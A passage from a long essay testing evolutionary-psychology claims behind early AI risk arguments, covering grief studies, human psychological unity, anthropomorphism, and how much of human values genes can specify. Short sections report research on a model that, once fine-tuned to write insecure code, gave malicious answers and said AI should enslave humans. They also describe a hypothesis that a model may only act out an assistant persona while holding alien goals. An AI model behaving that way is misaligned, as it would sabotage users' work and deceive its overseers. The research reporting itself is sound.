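Early AI risk writing made little use of these findings. The experiment that Yudkowsky praised most highly was about grief. His 2009 essay *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment* quotes the journalist Robert Wright's account of *Human Grief*, a Canadian study by Crawford, Salter and Jang (1989). The researchers asked people to imagine the deaths of two children of different ages and say which would cause the parents more grief. They turned the answers into a grief score for each of ten ages, from one day to 50 years.

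The grief scores rose with age until shortly before adolescence and then fell. Reproductive value, the number of children a person of a given age can still expect to have, follows the same pattern because a newborn may die before growing up and an older adult has fewer fertile years left. The scores correlated at 0.64 with Canadian reproductive values and at 0.92 with those of the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa. This was taken to suggest that Canadians' grief fits ancestral conditions better than those of modern Canada.

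The study had 436 participants, but the correlations rest on only ten ages. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.69 to 0.98 for the !Kung and 0.02 to 0.90 for Canada, so the two overlap considerably. Any curve that rises through childhood and then falls would also match reproductive value fairly well. For example, people might grieve most for a child whose parents had had time to know them and who still had a whole life ahead, which would produce the same shape. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked what the !Kung's own grief curve looked like.

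Yudkowsky used the study to separate the evolutionary reason for an emotion from the motive of the person who feels it. Selection may have shaped parental grief because children carry their parents' genes, but he did not think grieving parents were calculating lost descendants. This distinction doesn't depend on the correlation of 0.92. Even if a better study found no connection with the !Kung, parents would still mourn a child for the child's own sake.

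The table below lists the main findings, apart from the grief study, which has no comparable later test here.

| Finding | Early result | Later test | Does it recur? | Does that favour the evolutionary explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful parents have more daughters | 56% v. 48% girls; 2,972 people | Gelman: 47.7% girls over six *People* lists | Not shown | No; the theory could predict either result |
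| Fertile women prefer masculine faces | A few dozen women per study | Jones and colleagues: 584 women, no compelling evidence | Probably not | Nothing to explain so far |
| Romantic cues make men spend and take risks | Many small positive studies | Shanks: eight experiments, over 1,600 people, no effect | No | Nothing to explain so far |
| Pictures of eyes increase generosity | More giving in an anonymous game | Northover and colleagues: 26 experiments, no effect on amount | Not in money games | No; eyes may also suggest real surveillance |
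| Men value youth and looks more, women money | 10,047 people, 37 cultures | Walter: 14,399 people, 45 countries | Yes | Partly; best for age preferences |
| Men mind sexual infidelity more | 60% of men v. 17% of women; 202 students | Sagarin: 45 samples, about 0.26 standard deviations | Yes, but much smaller | Unclear; different beliefs about the sexes could explain it |
| Survival scenarios improve memory | Better recall than in other rating tasks | Scofield: 6–9% of variation between groups | Yes | No; zombies work better than predators |
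| Stepfathers kill young children more often | Over 100 times the rate | Nobes: 16 times, or about 6 allowing for age | Yes, but much smaller | Partly; other differences between families remain |

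## Does human psychological unity support the warning against anthropomorphism?

The claim that all humans share the same complex mental machinery is an explicit premise in one of Yudkowsky's best-known works on AI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) is a chapter in an Oxford University Press book about global catastrophes. Yudkowsky warns in it that people conclude too early that they understand AI. He puts much of this down to anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human qualities in things that aren't human. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

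1. A complex adaptation needs many genes that work together, so in a species that reproduces sexually it has to be universal.
2. The machinery of the mind consists of complex adaptations, so all humans share one basic design.
3. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human. We therefore evolved to predict other minds by putting ourselves in their place, which works because those minds resemble our own.
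4. Human minds fill only a tiny region of mind design space, and an AI could lie far outside it.
5. If we predict an AI by consulting our own minds, we are therefore likely to be wrong, and we may not notice that we are doing it.

Yudkowsky (2008) illustrates the last step with old science-fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked whether a giant insect would find her attractive, because he thought of attractiveness as a property of the woman. If challenged, he might reply that an advanced alien would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. But an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. The artist has made the same mistake again, this time about what the alien would want to become, and a longer argument would give him more chances to repeat it.

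### Ten genes

Yudkowsky supports the first step with the same kind of calculation as his 2002 example of the eye. Suppose an adaptation needs n genes, and each is present in a share p of the population, independently of the others. The share of people who have the complete set is then

pⁿ

If an adaptation requires ten genes that each have a frequency of 50%, only one person in 1,024 has the full adaptation. The table also includes two higher frequencies. Its last column is based on the assumption that the complete set raises reproduction by 10% and an incomplete set has no effect.

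| People with each gene | People with all ten | Average benefit of carrying one of the genes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 95% | 60% | 6.3% |
| 99% | 90% | 9.1% |

When each of the ten genes is present in 50% of people, someone who carries one almost never has the other nine, so the gene hardly ever helps. Once the other nine are common, nearly every carrier benefits, and selection drives the gene towards fixation, the point at which everyone has it. For 99% of people to have the complete set, about 99.9% must have each gene.

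In the blog post *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky explains that an adaptation of this kind evolves gene by gene rather than starting with ten genes at once, and that gene A has to become nearly universal before there is much selection for a gene B that depends on it. A reader objected that B can spread when only 20% of the population has A, as long as B does no harm without it. If B raises reproduction by 5% among people who have A, its average benefit is still 1%. The reader was right, but this changes how the genes spread more than it changes the outcome. As B becomes common, A becomes more useful, and both tend towards fixation.

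The genetics therefore supports a narrower claim than the second step. If a mental mechanism is a complex adaptation, the genes it requires will be nearly universal. The calculation doesn't show which mental abilities are complex adaptations and which are by-products or learned.

### How people can still differ

The calculation also applies only to necessary genes. Many genetic variants make a mechanism stronger, weaker, faster or slower without breaking it, and selection may leave several of them in the population. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), Tooby and Cosmides explained inherited differences in temperament mostly this way. They suggested that some of the variation is a side effect of defense against parasites, which spread less easily among hosts that differ biochemically.

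Differences in degree can have large effects. Kaj Sotala made this point to Yudkowsky's readers in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), a summary of a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. Like Tooby and Cosmides, Cochran and Harpending doubted that selection had had time to build new complex adaptations, but they thought minor changes could matter a great deal. Their examples include dogs, which people domesticated from wolves some 15,000 years ago. Male wolves work hard to raise their pups, and male dogs generally don't. A border collie learns a new command after about five repetitions, while a basset hound needs 80 to 100. These examples show that animals with nearly the same mental parts can behave very differently. Cochran and Harpending's conclusions about human populations are far more speculative, and nobody has bred people as strictly as breeders select dogs.

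Some species contain distinct types of individuals. Yudkowsky's one exception to psychological unity is that men and women may differ where selection has pushed the sexes in opposite directions. He thinks two complex designs can't otherwise persist in one gene pool, because one would replace the other or sexual reproduction would break both up by mixing their genes.

The ruff, a wading bird, is a counterexample to Yudkowsky's rule. Most males defend small territories on the breeding ground, some court females there without defending a territory, and a few look like females and mate by stealth. In 2016 two research teams traced these differences to a stretch of chromosome containing about 125 genes, which had flipped nearly four million years ago. The flipped stretch rarely exchanges genes with the normal version, so reproduction doesn't scramble it. The unusual males probably persist because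 their tactics work best when they are rare. Buss and colleagues had allowed for types whose success depends on being rare, so Yudkowsky's rule was stricter than that of the evolutionary psychologists he was following.

David Buller thinks that selection can maintain psychological differences as well as remove them, and he concludes in *Adapting Minds* (2005) that there may be no single human nature for evolutionary psychologists to discover. Tooby and Cosmides answer that types can differ by a simple switch. A gene on the Y chromosome starts male development, but men and women share nearly all the genes that build both kinds of body. Other human types, if there are any, might likewise result from switches between programs that everybody inherits.

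This answer preserves the claim that the genes are universal but weakens the second step, because people who share nearly all their genes could still have noticeably different minds. However, nobody has found human types as distinct as the ruff's. Buller's criticism shows that the genetics doesn't guarantee psychological unity, but it doesn't show that people differ in basic design.

### Do people everywhere make the same faces?

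As direct evidence of unity, Yudkowsky writes that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. For the expressions, he cites the psychologist Paul Ekman, who had visited the Fore of New Guinea in the 1960s, when many of them had seen few outsiders. Ekman and Wallace Friesen told them short stories, such as one about a person whose child had died, and asked them to choose the matching face from a few photographs. Most people chose the expected face, although they often failed to tell fear from surprise.

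The method makes agreement easy, because someone who guesses among three photographs will be right a third of the time, and someone who can only tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones will do better. Carlos Crivelli and colleagues (2016) studied teenagers in the Trobriand Islands, also in Papua New Guinea, and found less agreement than researchers usually find in the West. The Trobrianders consistently matched the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fear with anger and threat, whereas Spanish teenagers chose a scowl as the threatening face.

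Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on how people produce and recognise facial expressions. In those studies, people scowled when angry more often than chance, but only about 30% of the time, and they also scowled when concentrating or confused. The reviewers concluded that nobody can reliably infer an emotion from a face alone.

Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) found more uniformity. They trained a neural network to recognise 16 kinds of expression and ran it on six million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to go with particular situations, such as weddings or sport, and about 70% of this pattern was the same across 12 world regions. The people who labelled the training videos were English speakers in India, so the 16 categories reflect how one population names expressions. This is a weakness, but it doesn't easily explain why the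 same expressions go with the same occasions in so many places.

The studies suggest that some links between feeling, situation and expression recur around the world, with considerable variation. Yudkowsky's statement that every culture uses the same expressions is too strong, and so is his claim that the mechanics of evolution require this uniformity. The genetic argument concerns psychological machinery, and people with identical machinery could still learn different signals, just as they learn different languages. Psychological unity may therefore be real even if the Trobrianders read a gasp as a threat. By the same reasoning, shared expressions provide only modest support for it.

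### Stories about God and a supercomputer

The third and fifth steps are claims about human habits, and Yudkowsky cites an experiment on how people think about God for them. When the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil (1996) asked people about their beliefs, most said that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. The participants then read stories, including one in which a boy trapped in a river prays while God is answering a prayer elsewhere. When they retold the stories or answered questions about them, participants often described a God who finished one task before turning to the next.

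Another group read the same stories, but about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. They made similar mistakes, but significantly fewer. Yudkowsky concludes that people picture an AI as human even when they consciously believe it isn't.

The experiment gives limited support to this conclusion. Stories tell events one after another, and in the river story God is busy with another prayer and saves the boy "before long", so a reader may reasonably infer that God dealt with one prayer before the other. Barrett and Keil tested beliefs about attention and location, but the warning about AI mostly concerns motives, such as whether a machine would resent its makers or feel gratitude. People might be better or worse at keeping such motives out of their predictions.

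Plenty of other evidence shows that people anthropomorphize, and it doesn't depend on how or whether the habit evolved. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that mostly turned people's remarks into questions. He later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Many people now confide in chatbots that are far more convincing.

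### Does the warning need human unity?

The warning against anthropomorphism doesn't depend on the premise that all humans share one design. It also follows from two facts that hardly anyone disputes. People have practised predicting intelligent behaviour almost entirely on other people, and engineers don't make an AI the way evolution and childhood make a person. If someone expects anger or ambition from a machine only because intelligent people have those feelings, the machine's different origin removes that reason.

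If humans instead came in three types as different as the three types of male ruff, people would misjudge one another more often and might be less confident about judging strangers. An AI could still differ from all three types. People who misread a Trobriander's face have little reason to trust their instincts about a machine, so human diversity would, if anything, make the warning more persuasive.

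Psychological unity would help explain why people consult their own feelings to predict others, and why they don't notice themselves doing it. But the argument that this habit misleads us about AI doesn't depend on explaining why it works so well on other people. It requires only that people be similar enough for the habit to work, which is a much weaker claim than that they share a universal design.

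Yudkowsky's other versions of the warning support this. Yudkowsky (2006) blamed anthropomorphism for the belief that thunderbolts come from an angry god. Thor seems like a simple explanation because people take his anger for granted, although a mind capable of anger is vastly more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism. This version relies on the complexity of emotions, so it would work equally well if emotions differed from one tribe to the next.

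In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky (2008) emphasises causal structure, arguing that if something works very differently from a human brain, we have no reason to expect it to do what we would do. His main example is the biologists who, before the mid-1960s, expected animals to limit their breeding for the good of the group. In the 1970s Michael Wade tested what happens when selection does favour small groups, by repeatedly breeding from the flour beetle populations with the fewest members. The beetles became more cannibalistic. Selection doesn't favour kind solutions over cruel ones, so it can produce one that a kind-hearted biologist wouldn't have thought of.

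The warning against anthropomorphism therefore holds up. It doesn't depend even on the weak evolutionary claim, because existing machines are examples. AlphaZero plays chess at a superhuman level without any sign of wanting to humiliate its opponent.

### The size of mind design space

Yudkowsky himself writes that it is the "enormous space of possibilities" that rules out anthropomorphism. He describes a map with a tiny circle for all humans, a slightly larger circle around it for all biological life, and minds in general filling the rest. Humans and petunias share some ancient molecular machinery, but two AI designs might have nothing comparable in common.

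The idea of a space of possible minds is older than the AI risk literature and did not come from Tooby and Cosmides. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) traces it to a 1984 essay by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. He treats every mind as a piece of software and concludes that there are infinitely many possible minds. A critic of evolutionary psychology can accept both that premise and that conclusion.

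The size of the space of possible minds shows that being intelligent doesn't make a mind human-like, but it doesn't show that the AI systems people build will be unlike humans. Builders don't choose designs at random. Similarly, there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁴³¹) possible texts of 1,000 characters using only 26 letters and the space, and nearly all are gibberish. Yet almost every text a reader comes across makes sense, because people wrote it. To predict what a text will be like, we need to know how somebody produced it, not just how many texts are possible.

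AI engineers also usually modify designs that already work, so they explore a small part of the space of possible minds that Yudkowsky describes. Most leading systems share the transformer design and learned from overlapping collections of human-written text, which makes them much more alike than two minds picked at random from that space.

### Minds trained on human writing

The most serious objection to applying the 2008 warning to current systems is that a network learning to predict human writing can benefit from modelling whatever makes people write as they do. Representing something about anger, for example, helps it continue a furious letter of complaint. We would therefore expect training to make a language model resemble people in many ways, whether or not intelligence in general has anything human about it.

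If so, imagining oneself in the model's place will sometimes help predict its behavior. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Other researchers who saw this outcome on a list of possible results rated it very surprising. But if they had asked what sort of person would secretly sabotage a customer's code, they might have expected bad behavior outside coding too.

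*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the models differ from humans, but cites recent evidence of striking similarities in their abilities, their internal representations and how they process information.

The largest direct comparison of behaviour gives some support to both sides. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. They then measured how well various models predicted each response. A model's score for a response is

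−ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to what the person actually did. A model that gave it 80% scores 0.22, and one that gave it 20% scores 1.61, so lower scores mean a closer match.

Base models, which have only learned to predict text, became more human-like from one generation to the next. But Binz and colleagues found that further training, to follow instructions or solve problems, made them less human-like in almost every comparison. Training models to follow instructions reduced their similarity to humans by an average of 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 0.04 in Qwen2.5. The reduction rose to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

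These differences are small, and some of them may be improvements. The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning, where people make characteristic mistakes that developers want their models to avoid. A model that stops making them becomes less human-like without acquiring any strange motives. Further training can also make models more human-like. Centaur, which researchers had trained on the results of earlier psychology experiments, predicted human behaviour better even in new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations. How human-like a model becomes depends partly on what its developers train it to do.

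A model can also match people's answers without reaching them in the same way. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) argues that researchers still lack large, reliable tests of whether models reason as people do, because people rarely record their thinking step by step. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of circuits estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. It had learned that explanation from human text but had developed a different method of adding during training.

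More worryingly, a model's motives might differ from its apparent personality in the same way. According to the Persona Selection Model theory, a language model learns to imitate many characters, and later training selects the helpful assistant that users meet. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a rival hypothesis, in which the underlying model is an agent that is only playing the assistant and could have "alien or inscrutable" goals of its own. It also reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called advanced AI an "alien mind" because the process that produces it is so unlike biological cognition.

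The alien actor is an unproven hypothesis that researchers can use to test the persona theory. But human-like behaviour in ordinary conversation can't rule it out, since a good actor and a sincere assistant would give the same answers. To tell them apart, researchers would have to examine the model's internal workings or find situations in which the two would behave differently.

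## How much of human values can the genome specify?

A child gets some of its motives from its genes. The Santa Barbara programme holds that natural selection gave people a lot of specific knowledge and many specific preferences. Several writers on AI have answered that a genome is too small to hold so much detail, or that genes can't attach feelings to ideas a child hasn't learned yet. The argument from size is weak. The argument about unlearned ideas is stronger, though the people who accept it disagree about how much it rules out.

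### A wiring list won't fit

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. An adult brain has around 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Picking out one neuron from 100 billion takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 36.5 bits, so a list with a target for every synapse would need

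10¹⁴ × 36.5 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times the size of the genome, and the list would still leave out the strength of each connection.

Some animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans*, for example, has 302 neurons. Recording whether each possible connection between them exists would take about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold up to 200 million (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*).

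Human genes have to supply rules for growing a brain, and these rules can be short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of a billion neurons as briefly as a grid of a hundred. Neurons can also find their partners by the molecules on their surfaces. If each of 37 such molecules is either present or absent, there are 2³⁷ combinations, or about 137 billion, enough to give every neuron in the brain its own label.

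The arithmetic therefore shows that the genome can't list the brain's connections one by one. Innate structure is still possible, but only a limited amount of it can be detail that follows no pattern.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich made a simpler version of the argument in his book *Human Natures* (2000), where he wrote of a "gene shortage". Biologists then thought that humans had about 100,000 genes, which meant at least a billion synapses for each gene. Ehrlich concluded that genes could hardly control more than the most general aspects of behaviour. The estimate has since fallen to about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes the ratio of synapses to genes five times higher.

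The psychologist Gary Marcus replied in *The Birth of the Mind* (2004) that a gene works more like a rule of the form "if the cell is in this condition, make this protein" than like a part of the blueprint. Every cell carries a copy of the rule, so one gene can act in billions of places. Some genes also switch on many others. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory activated a gene called *eyeless* in the legs and wings of developing fruit flies, and eyes grew there.

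Marcus is right about this. A human hand contains billions of cells, yet nobody concludes from the much smaller number of genes that its shape must come from culture. But his reply shows only that genes could build detailed innate circuits for thought and feeling, and we need other evidence to find out whether they do.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and layouts, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents. An animal that does nearly everything well at birth will tend to outcompete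 one that needs a month of practice to reach the same level, unless conditions change so quickly that the practice is worth the delay.

Zador calls the mismatch between a small genome and a large brain the "genomic bottleneck". He, Shuvaev and two colleagues later tested whether a small set of instructions could specify a useful network. They used two artificial neural networks, a larger one that did a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and a smaller one that stood in for the genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the larger network, the smaller one produced the strength of the connection between them.

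The researchers trained the large network briefly, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections. The small network could reproduce them only roughly, because it had far fewer adjustable numbers. They rebuilt the large network from this rough version, trained it again, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times. At the end, they rebuilt it once more and tested it before any further training.

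| Task | Compression | Score at "birth" | Score of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score about 10% on any of these tests. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the connections of a digit-recognition network, its score fell to that level, so the small network had captured more than the overall mix of strong and weak connections. A network compressed about 3,500-fold played the video game BeamRider almost perfectly from the start. The network controlling a simulated cheetah was harder to compress, but with 4.9-fold compression the cheetah ran well on its first attempt.

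The inherited ability was usually narrow. A network that started out able to read digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. The photograph network transferred better. When the researchers reused only its first layer for reading house numbers, the compressed version reached 50% correct after 3.2 passes through the training data, while a direct copy of the uncompressed layer took 4.8. Compression seems to have kept the general visual features in that layer and dropped some irrelevant detail.

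These experiments are good evidence that a small genome can encode a skill, but they are a poor model of evolution. The researchers copied what each network had learned back into its genome, which they acknowledge animals can't do. Their highest compression was also far below the factor of 600,000 in the wiring-list calculation. They point out that the minimum size of the small network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so bigger brains should allow much more compression. But that minimum is only the size needed to tell the neurons apart, so it doesn't guarantee that the rebuilt brain would do anything useful.

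The model also gives every neuron a fixed label before learning starts. This is reasonable for a reflex or a spider's web-building, but much less so for a feeling about money or marriage, because the neurons that will represent those ideas don't yet have that role at birth.

### What experience builds

The best-known evidence that experience can determine what a piece of brain does comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur's laboratory operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eyes grew into the pathway that normally carries sound to the auditory cortex. In 2000 Jitendra Sharma and others in the laboratory reported that the auditory cortex of these animals had developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, and that the cells formed a map much like the one in visual cortex. Laurie von Melchner and colleagues trained rewired ferrets to go one way for a light and another way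 for a sound. The ferrets treated signals arriving through the rewired pathway as light.

So auditory cortex doesn't come with a fixed program that can only process sound. But the map in the rewired cortex was less orderly than a normal one, and the ferrets saw less sharply with it. Some of what makes visual cortex good at vision is evidently there before the eyes send any signals.

Blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues provide similar evidence in humans. In 2011, Lore Thaler and colleagues scanned the brains of two such men while playing them recordings of clicks. Their visual cortex was more active when the recordings contained echoes than when the echoes had been removed, but their auditory cortex showed no such difference.

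In 2023 the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed classic studies of this kind and argued that they reveal abilities the region already had in a weaker form. For example, visual cortex may always handle some spatial information from the other senses. In 2025 Makin's group published a study by Hunter Schone and colleagues with scans of three people from before and after an arm amputation. The brain's map of the hand hardly changed, even years later, although textbooks had taught that neighbouring body parts take over the missing hand's territory. This counts against the idea that any patch of cortex can take on any job at any time, but it doesn't contradict the work on newborn ferrets, because the study concerns adults.

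Research on faces has produced conflicting results. Zador cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any. But in 2017 Michael Arcaro and colleagues raised three monkeys without letting them see faces and found that they looked more at hands than at faces. The monkeys also lacked the patches of cortex that respond to faces in normal monkeys. Even if an interest in faces is innate, the patches seem to need experience to develop.

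Newborn behaviour is the main difficulty for the view that the cortex starts out nearly unstructured. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022, revised 2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, suggests asking three questions about any clever thing a baby does. The first is whether the behaviour is real, since researchers still dispute whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue. The second is whether the baby could have learned it; a three-month-old has already been awake for about four million seconds. The third is whether the cortex is involved. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run.

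In 2026 Clíona O'Doherty and colleagues published brain scans of 130 two-month-old babies, whose visual cortex already responded differently to different categories of object. This is earlier than many psychologists expected, but the babies could have learned it from two months of seeing. Tjitse van der Molen and colleagues had ruled out experience more thoroughly in 2025 by recording from human brain organoids, small pieces of tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. The neurons fired in structured sequences although the tissue had never received a signal from an eye or an ear. The activity of cortical tissue therefore isn't purely random at the start. But Byrnes claims only that the cortex's early output is no use to the animal, and recordings from organoids can't test that.

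### Cannell's universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell relied on the ferrets and the echolocators in his 2015 essay. In his view, people inherit a learning system, a reward system, a rough layout for the brain and a small set of simple circuits. They learn everything else that matters, including how to form sentences, plan, and judge whether a partner is attractive. He contrasted this with the massive modularity of Cosmides and Tooby.

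One reader objected that the same brain areas do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and even in different species. Cannell replied that location could explain much of this, since whichever area receives signals from the eyes will become visual. He accepted that infants have some innate responses. For example, a baby is born with basic taste detectors and a simple set of likes and dislikes, and learns to enjoy coffee much later.

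In a 2022 discussion Cannell also compared the brain's capacity of about 10¹⁵ bits with the genome's 10⁹, and said it was "simply a physical fact that most cognitive complexity is learned". This is probably right about quantities of information, but it implies much less about values than it seems to. A satellite navigation system may hold gigabytes of maps and only a few bytes for the destination, yet the destination determines where the driver ends up. Similarly, a few thousand bits of inherited preference could greatly influence what a person learns and does over a lifetime.

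### Can genes find the idea of death?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner offered an argument that doesn't depend on the size of the genome. He began with an engineer who wants to build an AI that values trees. The AI will learn what trees are during training, but nobody can say beforehand which parts of its network will represent them. So the engineer can't write code in advance that looks up the AI's idea of a tree and rewards it.

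Turner thought genes face the same obstacle with a child's idea of death:

1. To make someone afraid whenever they think about death, an innate circuit must connect to the neurons that represent death.
2. People learn about death, and the neurons that come to represent it differ from one person to the next.
3. Genes have no way to specify in advance which neurons those will be.
4. So genes can't directly wire a fear to the idea of death.

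Turner drew the same conclusion about thoughts of family, social status, infidelity and being scammed. If he is right, nobody inherits a circuit that fires exactly when they believe someone is cheating them, which would rule out the simplest kind of cheater detector. Genes can still connect feelings to the senses, because the nerve cells of the eye are in predictable places. Turner did not object to an innate detector for cute faces.

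One objection is that an idea might end up in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. Turner answered that people blind from birth have very differently organised brains and still care about others. A 2020 study by Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues weakens this answer. When people blind from birth felt 3D-printed faces, this activated much the same region that responds to faces in sighted people. Byrnes has a better answer. He grants that most people may store the idea of death in the same part of the brain, perhaps to within a millimetre, but thinks it implausible that they use the same individual neurons. Young children have no idea of death, and some cultures might have two separate ones.

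Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, objected that Turner had ignored the systems evolution built before the cortex, such as those that regulate hunger, fear and mating. He argued that as the cortex learns to predict signals from these systems, its concepts automatically become connected to them. Seeing a threatening stranger with a weapon triggers an old fear response, so a person learns to avoid such strangers without any gene that refers to weapons. Turner agreed that his essay should have said more about this, but doubted anyone had shown how much it explains.

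Turner's confidence in the argument has varied. Soon after publishing it, he put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at 8%, and a month later at 3%. In October 2024 he raised it to 30%, after he and others had developed gradient routing, a technique that controls which parts of an artificial network learn from which data. Engineers can use it to make a chosen ability develop in a chosen part of the network, and brains may do something similar. His estimate rose tenfold because of a machine learning technique, which suggests that there is little direct evidence about brains.

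### From juice to values

Turner's argument doesn't explain why most people fear death and love their families. Later in 2022, he and Quintin Pope proposed an explanation they called shard theory. It assumes that most of the brain's circuits start out random, that the brain learns to predict what it will sense, and that simple innate rewards strengthen whatever the brain was doing just before they arrived.

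Suppose a baby happens to grab a carton of juice and drinks some. The sugar triggers an innate reward, which strengthens the tendency to reach for juice when the child sees it. As the child learns more about the world, this tendency can draw on that knowledge, so the child learns to look for juice in the fridge and later to ask someone to buy it. Pope and Turner call such an influence on decisions a shard. An adult has many shards, each more active in some situations than in others, and decisions result from competition and compromise among them.

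On this view, the child comes to want juice, not merely the reward. That helps explain why most people who believe heroin would feel wonderful don't try it. Their existing values steer them away. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that plenty of people do become addicts, and that a theory of human values should help explain who does. The theory isn't detailed enough to do that, and nobody has yet measured a shard in a brain.

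### Innate drives, learned ideas

Much of shard theory's neuroscience comes from Byrnes, who gives genes a larger role than shard theory does. In *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which makes up over 90% of it and includes the cortex, and a Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Learning Subsystem starts out useless and improves with experience, while the Steering Subsystem works from birth, running reflexes and sending the rewards and other signals that determine what the Learning Subsystem learns. A squirrel's Steering Subsystem might reward burying nuts, while a human's might reward gaining status.

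Byrnes says that this isn't a blank slate. The cortex could have 50,000 different innate learning methods in 50,000 places and still count as learning from scratch by his definition, though he doubts it has that many. He also doesn't equate learning with culture. A bird might inherit a sense of what a good song sounds like, but no instructions for singing one, and find the song by trial and error. We could reasonably call the resulting song innate.

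The division also gives a reason for the brain to process visual input twice. The visual cortex learns its own patterns, so the genome can't specify in advance which of its neurons will respond to an approaching bird. To flee from the first hawk it sees, a mouse needs a second visual system with a fixed layout. Mammals have one in the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem.

Byrnes agrees with Turner that the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to learned ideas, but he proposes an indirect connection. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains it with laughter. The hypothalamus has circuits that produce laughter when an animal detects slight danger but is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles a baby. Other circuits, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict this response from activity in the cortex, keeping the connections that help predict it and weakening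 the rest. Years later, a joke about a social blunder can set off the same response, although the genes contain nothing about jokes.

Shame would work in a similar way. The Steering Subsystem has no concept of an eminent scientist, but a person who has learned to predict the innate signals that go with losing face can feel them after making a mistake in front of one.

Several findings are consistent with this theory. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues reported that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution put most of its species-specific instructions there. But these areas also control breathing, temperature and hormones, so many of those cell types may have nothing to do with teaching the cortex. Better evidence comes from songbirds, whose dopamine neurons signal whether a note was closer to the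 tutor's song or further from it. When a male sings to a mate, his brain suppresses these error signals, so his reward depends both on something he has learned and on whom he is with. According to Asterisk, however, the theory is far from validated in its details, and testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects.

### What heritability can tell us

Miller's main objection to shard theory came from behaviour genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences between people. Heritability is the fraction

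V_G / V_P

where V_P is how much a trait varies in some population and V_G is the part of that variation due to genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary. If the scores of identical twins correlate at 0.6 and those of fraternal twins at 0.4, doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.4, or 40%. The method assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect the trait.

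By this measure nearly everything about people is partly heritable. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined studies of over 14 million pairs of twins and found an average heritability of 49% across 17,804 traits. Values are partly heritable too. John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing reported in 2005 that genes accounted for about half the variation in Americans' political conservatism, while growing up in the same family accounted for only 11%.

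Miller argued that if genes only set up a few crude rewards before birth and experience does the rest, as in theories like Turner and Pope's, genetic influence should fade as people get older. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, according to one review. He also pointed to genetic influences on wiring throughout the cortex.

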